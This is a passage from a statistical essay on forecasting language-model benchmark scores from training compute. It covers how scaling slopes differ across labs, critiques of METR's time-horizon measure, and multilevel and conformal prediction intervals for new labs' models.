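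Knowing which lab will train a model is of limited value to a forecaster. The residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.5 logits, so even an exact estimate of the lab's level would leave a wide prediction interval for its next model.

Mertens and colleagues also use a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the terms of their regression. This method averages each term's contribution over every order in which the terms could enter. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation, labs for 14%, and shared progress for about 7%. The regression leaves the other 47% unexplained. Among models from the major labs alone, compute accounts for 45%.

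These percentages depend on the sample, so they are a poor guide to how much labs differ in general. When Mertens and colleagues split the major labs' models into two halves by compute, each half covered a narrower range of compute, and the labs' share rose to as much as 34%. Their headline result, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, also depends on the range of compute. The top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, which would outweigh even a 61-fold difference between labs.

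### Whether the slope changes with scale

The split by compute is the strongest evidence in this dataset against a single slope. Starting from a score of 50%, 100 times more compute would raise the score to about 90% at the lower-compute half's slope of 1.096, but to 72% at the higher-compute half's slope of 0.467.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no models in the lower half, so the change in slope between the halves could partly reflect which labs are present. In the lower half, Microsoft is 1.43 logits ahead of DeepSeek, equivalent to about 20 times the compute at that half's slope. In the upper half, the gap is only 0.05 logits, or 1.3 times the compute. If the two labs differed only in level, the compute factor would be about the same in both halves. But each half has only 61 models, divided among as many as ten labs, so a few unusual models could produce this result.

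Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed over time and found no significant difference. Their estimates for the three periods were 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80. The 95% interval for the change between the first and last periods runs from −0.22 to 0.54, so the slope could have risen a lot or fallen moderately. The test is also a weak check on the split by compute. Every period includes small models, so returns could diminish at high compute even if the average slope stayed the same from year to year. They had too few models to run a similar test for each lab, so their data do not show whether labs have different slopes.

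Errors in estimated compute may explain part of the shallow slope in the upper half. If all 16 models with compute figures from LifeArchitect.ai are in the upper half, they make up about a quarter of it. Random errors alone would have to be very large to reduce the slope from 1.096 to 0.467, with a variance about 1.35 times the variance of true log compute that remains after accounting for lab and period.

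That seems too much for a quarter of the models, but the remaining variance may be small, since a lab's large models from one period tend to use similar amounts of compute. After removing the 16 models, Mertens and colleagues refitted the whole sample but not the two halves. A lower slope at high compute is therefore plausible but not well established. A forecast for a frontier model should include the lower slope as one scenario, alongside the slope of 0.885 for all major labs.

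### How much of the variation comes from the benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues measured variation in slopes directly, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They added the log of the model's parameter count to their regression of benchmark scores, and let its slope vary by architecture, benchmark, contributor, type of deployment and combinations of these. They define the reliability of the average slope as

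R = β² / (β² + V)

where β is the average slope and V is the sum of the variances of all the random slopes. If every model and benchmark followed the same slope, V would be zero and R would be 1.

Hardy and colleagues found a reliability of 0.53 for raw scores. The variance of the slopes across contexts, V, is then 0.89 times β², the square of the average slope, so their standard deviation is 94% of the average slope. Each context is a combination of benchmark, architecture, contributor and deployment. If the slopes are normally distributed, about one context in seven has a negative slope, meaning that larger models tend to do worse.

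The figure of 0.53 does not measure how much labs differ, because none of the four groupings is the lab that trained the model. The contributor is closest, but for a fine-tune it may be a volunteer who had no part in the original training. V also includes differences between benchmarks, which would be large even if every lab had the same curve. The scores are percentages, and a slope of 0.8 logits adds about 20 points per tenfold increase when the score is near 50%, but only about 7 points near 10%. Easy and hard benchmarks will therefore have different slopes in this regression.

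Hardy and colleagues then estimated a general factor, the ability that all the benchmarks measure in common, and related it to model size, with a slope reliability of 0.97. Since the general factor excludes what is specific to each benchmark, much of the variation in raw slopes probably comes from the benchmarks. In support of this, they also found that benchmarks account for by far the largest share of the variation in scores, ahead of contributors, architectures and deployment types, and that progress with scale on one benchmark can go with worse performance on another. However, the general factor comes from a different kind of statistical model, so the rise in reliability from 0.53 to 0.97 cannot be attributed to the benchmarks alone.

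The two reliabilities imply very different forecasts. By the same formula, 0.97 corresponds to a standard deviation of 18% of the average slope. Suppose these percentages also apply to compute, the average slope is 0.79 logits, and a model scores 50%. With 100 times more compute, a slope within one standard deviation of the average gives a score between 79% and 86% if reliability is 0.97, and between 52% and 96% if it is 0.53. Forecasters should therefore allow for much more variation in slope when predicting one benchmark than when predicting a broad index of ability.

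### Slopes estimated from two or three sizes

The multilingual benchmark by Romanou and colleagues avoids mixing different benchmarks, because every model answers the same questions. The table gives the slope between the smallest and largest models in each of five families, in logits per tenfold increase in parameters. The scores are not corrected for guessing.

| Family | Parameters | Score in original languages | Slope in original languages | Slope in English |
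|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 billion | 34.7% to 54.5% | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 to 27 billion | 45.1% to 59.9% | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Aya Expanse | 8 to 32 billion | 39.4% to 48.0% | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 to 32 billion | 54.5% to 58.6% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Apertus | 8 to 70 billion | 38.0% to 38.5% | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The families rank in the same order in English as in the original languages, so the differences are unlikely to be noise from the translation or from difficulty with particular languages. But both columns come from the same training runs, so if a family's largest model turned out badly, both of its slopes would be too low.

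This matters because each slope is estimated from two models. The slopes in the original languages have a standard deviation of 0.34. Five families with the same true slope would produce estimates that vary this much if individual models typically fell 0.18 logits above or below their family's line, which is four or five percentage points for a model near 50%. Models from one major lab scatter by much more than that on MMLU-Pro, about 0.5 logits. Models in one family should scatter less than models from one lab, but probably not so little that we can conclude from the table that the slopes differ.

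The slopes can also differ for ordinary reasons. Parameter counts leave out training data, so a lab that trained its small model on relatively more tokens would appear to gain less from size. A family whose small model is already strong may have less room to improve on these questions. For example, Qwen 3's 8-billion-parameter model scored as high as Llama 3.1's 70-billion-parameter model.

Slopes look much more alike when one team trains every model on the same data. In *Scaling Laws for Galaxy Images*, Walmsley, Bowles and colleagues (2024) trained five families of image-recognition models, each with a different architecture, on galaxy images labeled by volunteers. Some families had lower losses than others, but all five improved along power laws with similar exponents as the number of labeled images grew, so their curves were nearly parallel. This agrees with an earlier claim by Hestness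 and colleagues that changing the architecture shifts the curve without changing its exponent.

The result covers only a fourfold range, from about 120,000 to 490,000 images, because no more labels exist. Different exponents are hard to tell apart over such a short range. If two families had exponents of 0.10 and 0.15, their losses would diverge by only 7% over a fourfold increase in data, but by 26% over a hundredfold increase. With fewer than 120,000 images, performance dropped faster than the power law predicts.

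For language models, the galaxy result mainly suggests where differences in slope might come from. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that pretraining data determines how loss relates to task performance, while architecture has little effect. If data influences slopes similarly, families trained on the same text should have similar slopes, and families from labs with different text may not. A comparison of labs could test this only if the labs trained models of several sizes on a shared dataset, which competing labs have little reason to do.

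Even in the galaxy experiments, the common slope applied only to data. Walmsley and colleagues found that adding parameters helped on some tasks, such as counting spiral arms, but made no measurable difference on others, such as detecting a central bar. With the full set of images, the two newest architectures benefited most from extra parameters, while with a quarter of the images, only the oldest, ResNet, gained much. A slope fitted to parameters or total compute can therefore differ between families even when they all gain equally from more data.

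## Combining tasks into one trend

Forecasters usually deal with differences between tasks, such as those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, by averaging the scores and extrapolating the average.

An average across tasks is smoother than the individual scores because errors that affect only one task partly cancel, and because sudden improvements on different tasks happen at different scales. Suppose ten tasks each jump from 0% to 100%, at ten evenly spaced points along the compute axis. The average rises in regular steps of 10 percentage points, even though each task improves all at once. A forecaster could extend that average quite accurately without knowing which task will jump next.

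Errors that all the tasks share don't cancel. If forecast errors on single tasks have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, the error of an average over K tasks has a standard deviation of

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the forecast error on each task has a standard deviation (σ) of 10 percentage points and errors on different tasks have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, averaging 25 tasks reduces the error to 5.7 points, but averaging 100 only reduces it to 5.5. An unusually efficient model will beat its forecast on most tasks at once, so extra tasks cannot make up for having too few models or labs.

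In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen compared how predictable average scores and single-task scores are, using BIG-Bench, MMLU and 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. He used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then calculated the compute needed to reach that loss with the best mix of the two. He fitted S-shaped curves to the weaker models' scores and used them to predict the stronger models' scores. Over a tenfold increase in compute, the average error for the combined benchmarks was 6 percentage points.

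Single tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for over half of them, but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. The curves still beat both chance and a baseline that used each task's average score. Steep rises were hard to predict from weak models alone, both for single tasks and for the combined benchmarks. The method assigns the same loss to any two models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, so part of the 6-point error probably comes from differences between labs.

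### Why the last gain did not predict the next

A year earlier, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It compared each task's gain between two sizes of a model with its gain at the next size up. For DeepMind's Gopher, the gain up to 7 billion parameters did not correlate with the gain from 7 to 280 billion. For Google's PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion. Converting Gopher's scores from percentages to logits made no difference.

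The post's author doubted that noise was the explanation, because noise should make the correlation negative. If the middle model gets lucky on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. But real differences between tasks push the correlation up, and the two effects can offset each other. For two equal steps in scale, the correlation between successive gains is

(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

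where τ is the standard deviation of true gains across tasks and σ is the standard deviation of the error in each score. It is −0.5 if all tasks improve equally, 0 if τ equals σ, and 0.5 if τ is twice σ.

The effects don't have to cancel exactly every time, a coincidence the author thought unlikely. With 62 tasks, a figure one commenter mentions, a correlation between about −0.25 and 0.25 is hard to distinguish from zero, so τ could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4 times σ. S-shaped curves also lower the correlation, since a task that has just improved a lot may be close to its ceiling.

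Commenters pointed out that the comparisons used very few models, and this is probably the main problem. If τ equals σ, only a third of the variation in gains between two models reflects real differences between tasks. Fitting slopes to five evenly spaced models raises the share to 91%. Epoch AI gives the same explanation for why earlier analyses found no predictability. Lourie et al. and Krajewski et al. later found that only some tasks are predictable.

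### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, combines tasks in a different way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rank tasks by how long they take a skilled human. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The equation for the chance p that model m completes a task of length t is

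logit(p) = β_m · (log h_m − log t)

Here h_m is the model's 50% time horizon and β_m is the slope, which sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h_m · (1/4)^(1/β_m), which is closer to the 50% horizon when the slope is steeper. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.8 to 1.0.

The equation resembles those of item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate both people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same answers. METR instead measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time, so it can fit each AI model separately.

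By March 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and each model typically attempted each task eight times. A family is a group of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 20 tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a task that is alone in its family. The family would count 20 times as much if METR treated its tasks as independent, and the same as that one task if METR treated them as copies.

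A time horizon is largely an average score expressed in more intuitive units. *How to game the METR plot* reproduced METR's trend from each model's overall accuracy, the task lengths and a fixed slope, without using data on which tasks each model had solved. A METR employee replied that the trend does not depend on the logistic curve. It arises because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a log scale and models' average scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

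Small differences in score then become large differences in horizon. One commenter gives average scores of 66% for OpenAI's o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about three times o3's. The average also doesn't show which tasks a model fails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed nearly 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of those that take two to four hours. Only six tasks were that long, and most were cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic avoided training on cybersecurity because of its potential for misuse.

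### What METR's intervals cover

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap at three levels. For each model, it draws task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve, so similar tasks don't count as separate evidence.

The resulting intervals account for chance in individual attempts and in the selection of tasks. They are wide, and wider still for the best models because the suite has few long tasks. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which reduced the upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude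 Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, with an estimate of 12 hours.

The bootstrap assumes that the shape of the curve and the recorded task lengths are correct. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Resampling also can't add kinds of work that the suite lacks. All the tasks in the original suite have automatic scoring, and none requires working with other people. In a follow-up on other types of task, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The bootstrap also treats each AI model as fixed, so its interval leaves out how much another training run from the same recipe might differ, which a forecast for a model that nobody has trained needs to include.

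The trend across models is more certain than any single model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues explain that a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. If it doubled them all, the trend line would move up without becoming steeper. Errors that affect only long tasks are a bigger problem because they change the horizons of recent models most. METR notes that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort how much progress appears to have accelerated in 2025.

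### The March 2026 tests

METR examined its other assumptions in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), after correcting a mistake that had made all the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR tested how well different curves predict results on unfamiliar tasks. For each model, it left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the others and predicted the results for the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model had the lowest error on both measures. METR also tried moving each model's slope toward the average, and predictions kept improving as the slopes got closer, until all models shared one slope.

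This is good evidence for pooling in a real dataset, since giving each model its own slope adds more noise than information. However, that slope relates success to task length, so the result doesn't show that labs gain equally from extra compute. The test also involves predicting results on new tasks for models already in the data, which is easier than predicting results for a new model.

The shape of the curve matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost zero probability. The fitted slope is therefore shallower, so the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon then fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered data showed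 better performance.

METR also estimated the effect of errors in task length. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR added further simulated noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6, with and without the public tasks. Most of the uncorrected figures were back-calculated from METR's published percentage changes.

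| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks only | Private tasks, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 7.2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 7.0 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 7.5 hours | 5.2 hours |

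After the noise correction, the choice of curve makes little difference. The correction is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction from 0% to 60%. A simpler check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

Leaving out the public tasks reduced the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Estimates for most other models changed by 5–10%. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public eight-hour machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem.

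All the values in the table fall within the 5-to-66-hour interval, though some barely do. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of analysis choices.

### Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty

Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI models. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task involves a limited resource or is hard to restart after a mistake. Among tasks of the same length, each additional factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

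The average relation between length and difficulty may not be a straight line either. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated difficulty from models' results and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, did not assume a straight line and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Their flexible curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. If they are right, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

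Another LessWrong post, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with an item response model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. (It also compared four shapes of growth over time.) The model has this general form:

logit(p) = a_k · (θ_m − d_k)

d_k = c + g · log t_k + r_k

In these equations, θ_m is the ability of model m, d_k is the difficulty of task k, and a_k is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The constants c and g set the average difficulty of tasks of length t_k, and r_k is the difference between task k's difficulty and that average. METR's equation has no r_k.

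With this extra term, "80% success" can mean two things. The post's "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty, while the "marginal" horizon uses a randomly drawn task instead.

The 80% horizon for tasks of average difficulty can be much longer than the 80% horizon for random tasks. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all tasks of a given length are 3 logits easier than average and half are 3 logits harder. A model with an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty would have a 99% chance on the easy ones and a 17% chance on the hard ones, so its chance on a random task would be 58%. To reach 80% on random tasks, it would need a 97% chance at average difficulty. If halving a task's length adds 0.6 logits, the tasks would have to be about a tenth as long. The two 50% horizons would be equal because the easy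 and hard tasks balance at that level.

The post claimed that METR reports horizons for tasks of average difficulty and therefore overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty but 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen one.

METR staff replied that their method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to the results of all tasks at each length, including unusually hard ones, so differences in difficulty already make the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. The author conceded that calling METR's horizons typical was wrong, but maintained that the horizons don't match the marginal definition either, because METR never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty.

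The size of the marginal horizons is still disputed. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, used the marginal definition in his own Bayesian model and, for recent leading models, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that the reanalysis overstates the variation in difficulty because it treats measured and estimated task lengths alike. If a researcher estimates that a ten-hour task takes two hours, it looks extremely hard for a two-hour task. Barry had heard that for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured time.

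The public data give only one length for each task, so they can't show how much of the apparent variation in difficulty is error in the lengths. The post's author accepted that the answer would therefore depend heavily on the prior. Tomas Korenblit later refitted the model with an allowance for these errors based on Barry's figure, and reported that the results differed little from those with a smaller allowance.

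METR's March tests suggest that the factor of ten is too large. One test used local regression, which estimates the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length, both easy and hard. This method is close to the marginal definition and doesn't require a model of difficulty. It put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at a little over an hour, almost the same as the estimate from the logistic curve. The reanalysis gave about 6 minutes for the best models in its data, which were released only a few months before Opus 4.6. Local regression still relies on the recorded lengths and smooths over half the data at a time, so it cannot determine the exact value.

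### Strengths on particular tasks

An item response model with one ability per model assumes that all models find roughly the same tasks difficult. A model that does unexpectedly well on one kind of task, as Opus 4.6 did on RE-Bench, has what statisticians call an interaction with it. A score for model m on task k can be divided into five parts:

score = μ + u_m + v_k + w_mk + e_mk

Here μ is the overall average, u_m is model m's general ability, and v_k is how easy task k is for all models. The interaction w_mk is the model's particular strength or weakness on that task, and e_mk is noise. If each model has only one score on each task, the data contain only the sum of w_mk and e_mk, and no analysis can separate them without further assumptions. The difference matters for forecasting because only a real strength can carry over to the lab's next model.

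*DEPART* had scores in many languages for most benchmarks, and these repeated measurements made it possible to estimate interactions between models and benchmarks separately. The interactions accounted for 46.3% of the variance in reasoning scores, more than general differences between the models. On language-understanding tasks, general differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance. These shares are imprecise because there were only seven models, but they suggest that an average score is much more informative about understanding than about reasoning.

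METR's repeated attempts serve the same purpose. A model with a 50% chance of completing a task would fail all eight attempts only 0.4% of the time, so a complete failure is unlikely to be bad luck. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between models. If every model's results varied equally across tasks, about 27% of that variation would be specific to the model, including some noise from the attempts.

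Averaging over K independent tasks divides the variance of these interactions by K. This works well for a broad benchmark, but a leading model's horizon depends mostly on the few longest tasks. Several of those can belong to one family or require the same skill, which leaves even fewer independent tasks.

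## Forecasting a model from a lab or family outside the record

A lab's particular strengths can carry over to its next model, but a forecaster cannot estimate them for a lab that has no models in the record. A multilevel model then uses the average curve as its central forecast. The interval has to allow for noise in the new run, and for how far the new lab's curve may lie from the average. If labs' departures in level and slope are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

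σ² + τ² + τ_b² · d²

As before, σ is the standard deviation of runs around their own lab's curve, τ is the standard deviation across labs of the curves' levels at the centre of the data, and τ_b is the standard deviation across labs of their slopes. The distance d is the number of powers of ten between the target's compute and the centre of the data.

Suppose σ is 1, τ is 0.5 and τ_b is 0.2, and the target has 10,000 times the compute at the centre of the data, so d is 4. The variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 1.89, and the standard deviation is 1.37 logits. With only noise between runs, it would be 1.0. Differences in slope account for almost three quarters of the added variance. The table shows the effect on a central forecast of 80%.

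| Evidence about the lab | Standard deviation in logits | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Its curve is known exactly | 1.00 | 44% to 95% |
| Three runs around the centre of the data, each a factor of ten apart | 1.32 | 31% to 97% |
| No runs | 1.37 | 29% to 97% |

Three small runs barely help because they cover too short a range of compute to measure the lab's slope. The group terms matter more when runs are less noisy. If σ, the noise between runs, were 0.5, the standard deviation for a new lab would be 1.07, more than double σ.

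A pooled fit can hide this problem. Differences between labs inflate its residuals to about 1.1 logits, so its interval is about the right width near the centre of the data. But the interval hardly widens as the target moves away from the centre, while the true uncertainty keeps growing.

Cai and colleagues build their prediction intervals by simulation. They repeatedly draw values for the model's constants, then a level for the family, then a score, and take the middle 95% of the scores. For families in the record, they found that most of the intervals' width came from the scatter of scores around their expected values, and much less came from errors in the estimated constants. The intervals were widest for GPQA and MuSR, two reasoning tests on which scores did not rise cleanly with model size.

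In those simulations, the family's level comes from a distribution that already reflects its smaller models. For a new family, a forecaster would have to draw the level from the distribution of all families, which is much wider. For the 8-billion-parameter model considered earlier, belonging to a family at the top of the 95% range instead of an average one would have the same effect as multiplying its training compute by roughly 20 to 40, depending on the skill.

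### Uncertainty in the constants

The variance formula assumes that the forecaster knows the average curve and all three standard deviations. An average estimated from ten labs would differ from the true average by chance, even if each lab's curve were known exactly. This error adds a tenth of the variance between labs to the forecast variance, which raises the standard deviation in the example from 1.37 to 1.41.

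Uncertainty about τ_b matters more, because the formula multiplies τ_b² by 16 when d is 4. If ten exactly known slopes had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for τ_b would be 0.14 to 0.37. The standard deviation of the forecast could then be from about 1.25 to 1.84 logits.

Levels and slopes may also be correlated, which adds 2 · d · ρ · τ · τ_b to the variance, where ρ is the correlation. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the standard deviation to 1.51, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 1.22. Good training data might improve both level and slope, while labs with strong small models might have less to gain from scale. With ten labs, an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about a third, which is probably too large to tell which effect is stronger.

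### What has to be exchangeable

The variance formula holds only if the new lab's level and slope come from the same distribution as those of the labs in the record. The new lab's runs must also scatter around their curve as much as other labs' runs do around theirs, even at a scale where the record may have no runs.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves that convert loss to task scores, using models of up to 1 billion parameters from one research project. They then tested the curves on other models, supplying the true loss so that any error came from the conversion. Errors were about four times larger for Pythia and OLMo-Hybrid, two families from outside that project, than for new random seeds of familiar recipes. OLMo-Hybrid also combines a transformer with a different type of network. The test changes data, size and architecture together,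 so it doesn't show which change caused the larger errors.

Frontier labs are unlikely to be a random sample of all labs, since efficient labs may find it easier to raise money for a frontier run. Suppose only the top fifth of labs by level can pay for one. With τ at 0.5, those labs would average 0.70 logits above the mean for all labs, with a standard deviation of only 0.23. A central forecast of 80% based on all labs should then rise to 89%.

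Using only frontier labs would remove that bias but leave about ten labs to estimate an average curve and three standard deviations. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the average level from frontier labs and use the wider record to help estimate how much slopes vary.

### The leading model is a maximum

A forecast of the best model at some future date differs from a forecast for a single lab because it predicts the highest score among all the labs. If K labs each train one model independently, and each model has probability F(x) of scoring below x, then the highest score is below x with probability F(x)^K.

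Suppose ten new labs each train a model with the compute in the example, and the central forecast for each is 80%. The median forecast for the best of the ten is 97%, with a 90% interval from 91% to 99%. The interval for any one of these models runs from 29% to 97%, so using it for the best model would put most of the probability on values that are too low.

Assuming that forecast errors are independent across labs exaggerates the gain from having many labs. If the forecaster's average slope is too high, the forecasts for all ten labs are too high. This shared error widens the interval for the best model, and adding labs does not offset it. Labs that train on similar data or learn from the same teacher model also tend to miss their forecasts in the same direction.

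A forecaster could instead fit a trend to the models that led at successive dates, since those are maxima too. That works if the number of serious competitors and the spread between them stay about the same. The expected best of five draws from a normal distribution is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of twenty is 1.87. With a standard deviation of 1.37 logits, going from five labs to twenty would raise the expected leading score by almost 1 logit, even if the typical lab did not improve. A forecaster who attributed this gain to compute would overestimate the gain from the next increase in compute.

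### Conditioning on measured features

Labs that are not exchangeable as they stand may become so once the model includes the features that distinguish them. Part of a lab's departure in level then follows from what the forecaster can measure:

u_j = γ · z_j + w_j

Here z_j is a feature of lab j, such as the share of code in its training data, and γ is the feature's effect. Only the remainder w_j has to be exchangeable across labs. The average compute in Mundlak's regression is one such feature.

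Features mainly improve the central forecast. If they explained half the variance in levels, τ would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, but the standard deviation in the example would fall only from 1.37 to 1.33. Narrowing the interval much further would require features that explain why slopes differ, and few records have enough models per lab to find them.

Forecasters also cannot use features that nobody publishes, which rules out most details of closed models' training data. They cannot estimate a feature's effect from the record if no lab in it has that feature. For example, a regression fitted before labs trained models to reason at length has no coefficient for that training. With ten labs, estimating the effects of more than one or two features would probably add more noise than it removed.

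Selection on the result itself, as when labs discard their bad runs, is even harder to correct. Cai and colleagues face a related problem with missing scores. Of their 285 models, 168 appear in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 215 in the second, so only 98 appear in both. They assume that, given a model's abilities, whether a score is missing doesn't depend on its value, and they acknowledge that their results could be biased if this is wrong.

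### How conformal prediction works

The intervals described so far depend on a statistical model of how labs and runs vary. In conformal prediction, the analyst instead fits a curve to part of the data, predicts the rest, and uses the sizes of the errors to set the width of the interval.

Suppose the analyst holds out 19 runs and ranks their errors from smallest to largest, ignoring the sign. If a new run is exchangeable with those 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest held-out error. The forecast plus or minus that error is a 90% prediction interval. In general, for n held-out runs and a miss rate of α, the analyst uses the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

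This guarantee holds even if the equation is wrong, because a bad equation produces large errors and therefore a wide band. Bryant and Liu point out that a bootstrap interval shrinks as the grid grows, even though a new run would still be noisy and the equation might still be wrong.

The guarantee is an average over many sets of held-out runs and many new runs. A 90% band could contain 98% of small models and 60% of large ones and still be correct on average. The guarantee does not hold when the new run is not exchangeable with the held-out ones. In an extrapolation, the new run has more compute than any run in the data, and errors usually grow with distance from the data. Giving more weight to the held-out runs most like the target does not solve this when none of them has close to the target's compute.

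### Calibrating along the axis of extrapolation

Bryant and Liu predict high-compute runs from low-compute ones in their existing data, so that the held-out errors resemble those of a real forecast. They sort the runs by compute, fit the equation to the lowest 40% and predict the rest. They then raise the cutoff 5 percentage points at a time, up to 85%, and refit the equation at each step. For a forecast that extrapolates in unique data, they sort the runs by the amount of unique data instead.

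Each error is log L̂ − log L, where L̂ is the predicted loss and L is the observed loss. A 90% band leaves out about 5% of the errors at each end, so it need not be symmetric. Suppose the equation more often predicts too high a loss than too low, and the error limits are −0.01 and 0.04. For a predicted loss of 2.00, the band for the observed loss would run from 1.92 to 2.02.

This is sensible, but the ranking argument no longer applies. The procedure predicts the runs that used the most compute ten times, once from each cut. On the Chinchilla grid, it yields roughly 800 errors from about 130 runs, and errors for the same run tend to be similar. It also pools errors from short and long extrapolations, so the band is the same percentage of the predicted loss whether the target is just beyond the data or far outside it. There is some bias in the other direction, toward a wider band, because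 the early fits use less data than the final one and probably make larger errors.

Bryant and Liu show the bands in charts for several grids, but their account of the method gives no coverage rate. In their furthest test, they predict the losses of seven large models from the Farseer project, trained with 1.7 to 5.4 times more compute than any run in the fit. Their equation and Farseer's both gave predictions close to the observed losses, with narrow bands, while the Chinchilla law's predictions were too high and its band was wider. Seven runs are too few to check a 90% band. Even if all seven fell inside it, the true coverage could be as low as 65%, because a band with 65% coverage would still contain all seven about 5% of the time if their errors were independent.

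The test also covers less than a tenfold range. All the runs come from one recipe, so a band calibrated this way does not account for differences between labs.

### Holding out whole labs

A conformal interval for a new lab has to treat the lab as the unit. If the analyst holds out individual runs, other runs from the same lab remain in the fit, and the errors will be smaller than those for an unfamiliar lab. Holding out whole labs fixes this, but a lab with 40 models would still dominate the errors. The analyst can prevent that by picking one model at random from each held-out lab. The ranking argument then applies if the new lab is exchangeable with the held-out labs and the new model is like a random pick from its own lab.

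The number of labs limits how well this works. With nine or ten held-out labs, the 90% band extends as far as the largest error, so one unusual lab sets the width. With five, even a band that wide guarantees only 83% coverage. The analyst also needs more labs to fit the curve. Leaving out one lab at a time uses the data better, but each error then comes from a slightly different fit, which weakens the guarantee.

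To include the effect of scale, the analyst would fit the curve to other labs' smaller models and predict each held-out lab's largest model. The errors would reflect both differences between labs and the extrapolation, but they would still be a poor guide to the error for a target further beyond the data than any of the tests. For most records, it is more practical to use a multilevel model with cautious values for τ and τ_b and to use the held-out labs as a rough check on its intervals.

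### When no lab in the record is comparable

When the record contains no lab that a forecaster would accept as similar to the new one, the simplest response is to widen the interval. In the running example, raising τ to 1 and τ_b to 0.37 gives a 90% interval from 12% to 99%. An interval that wide has little practical use, but the data would not justify a narrower one.

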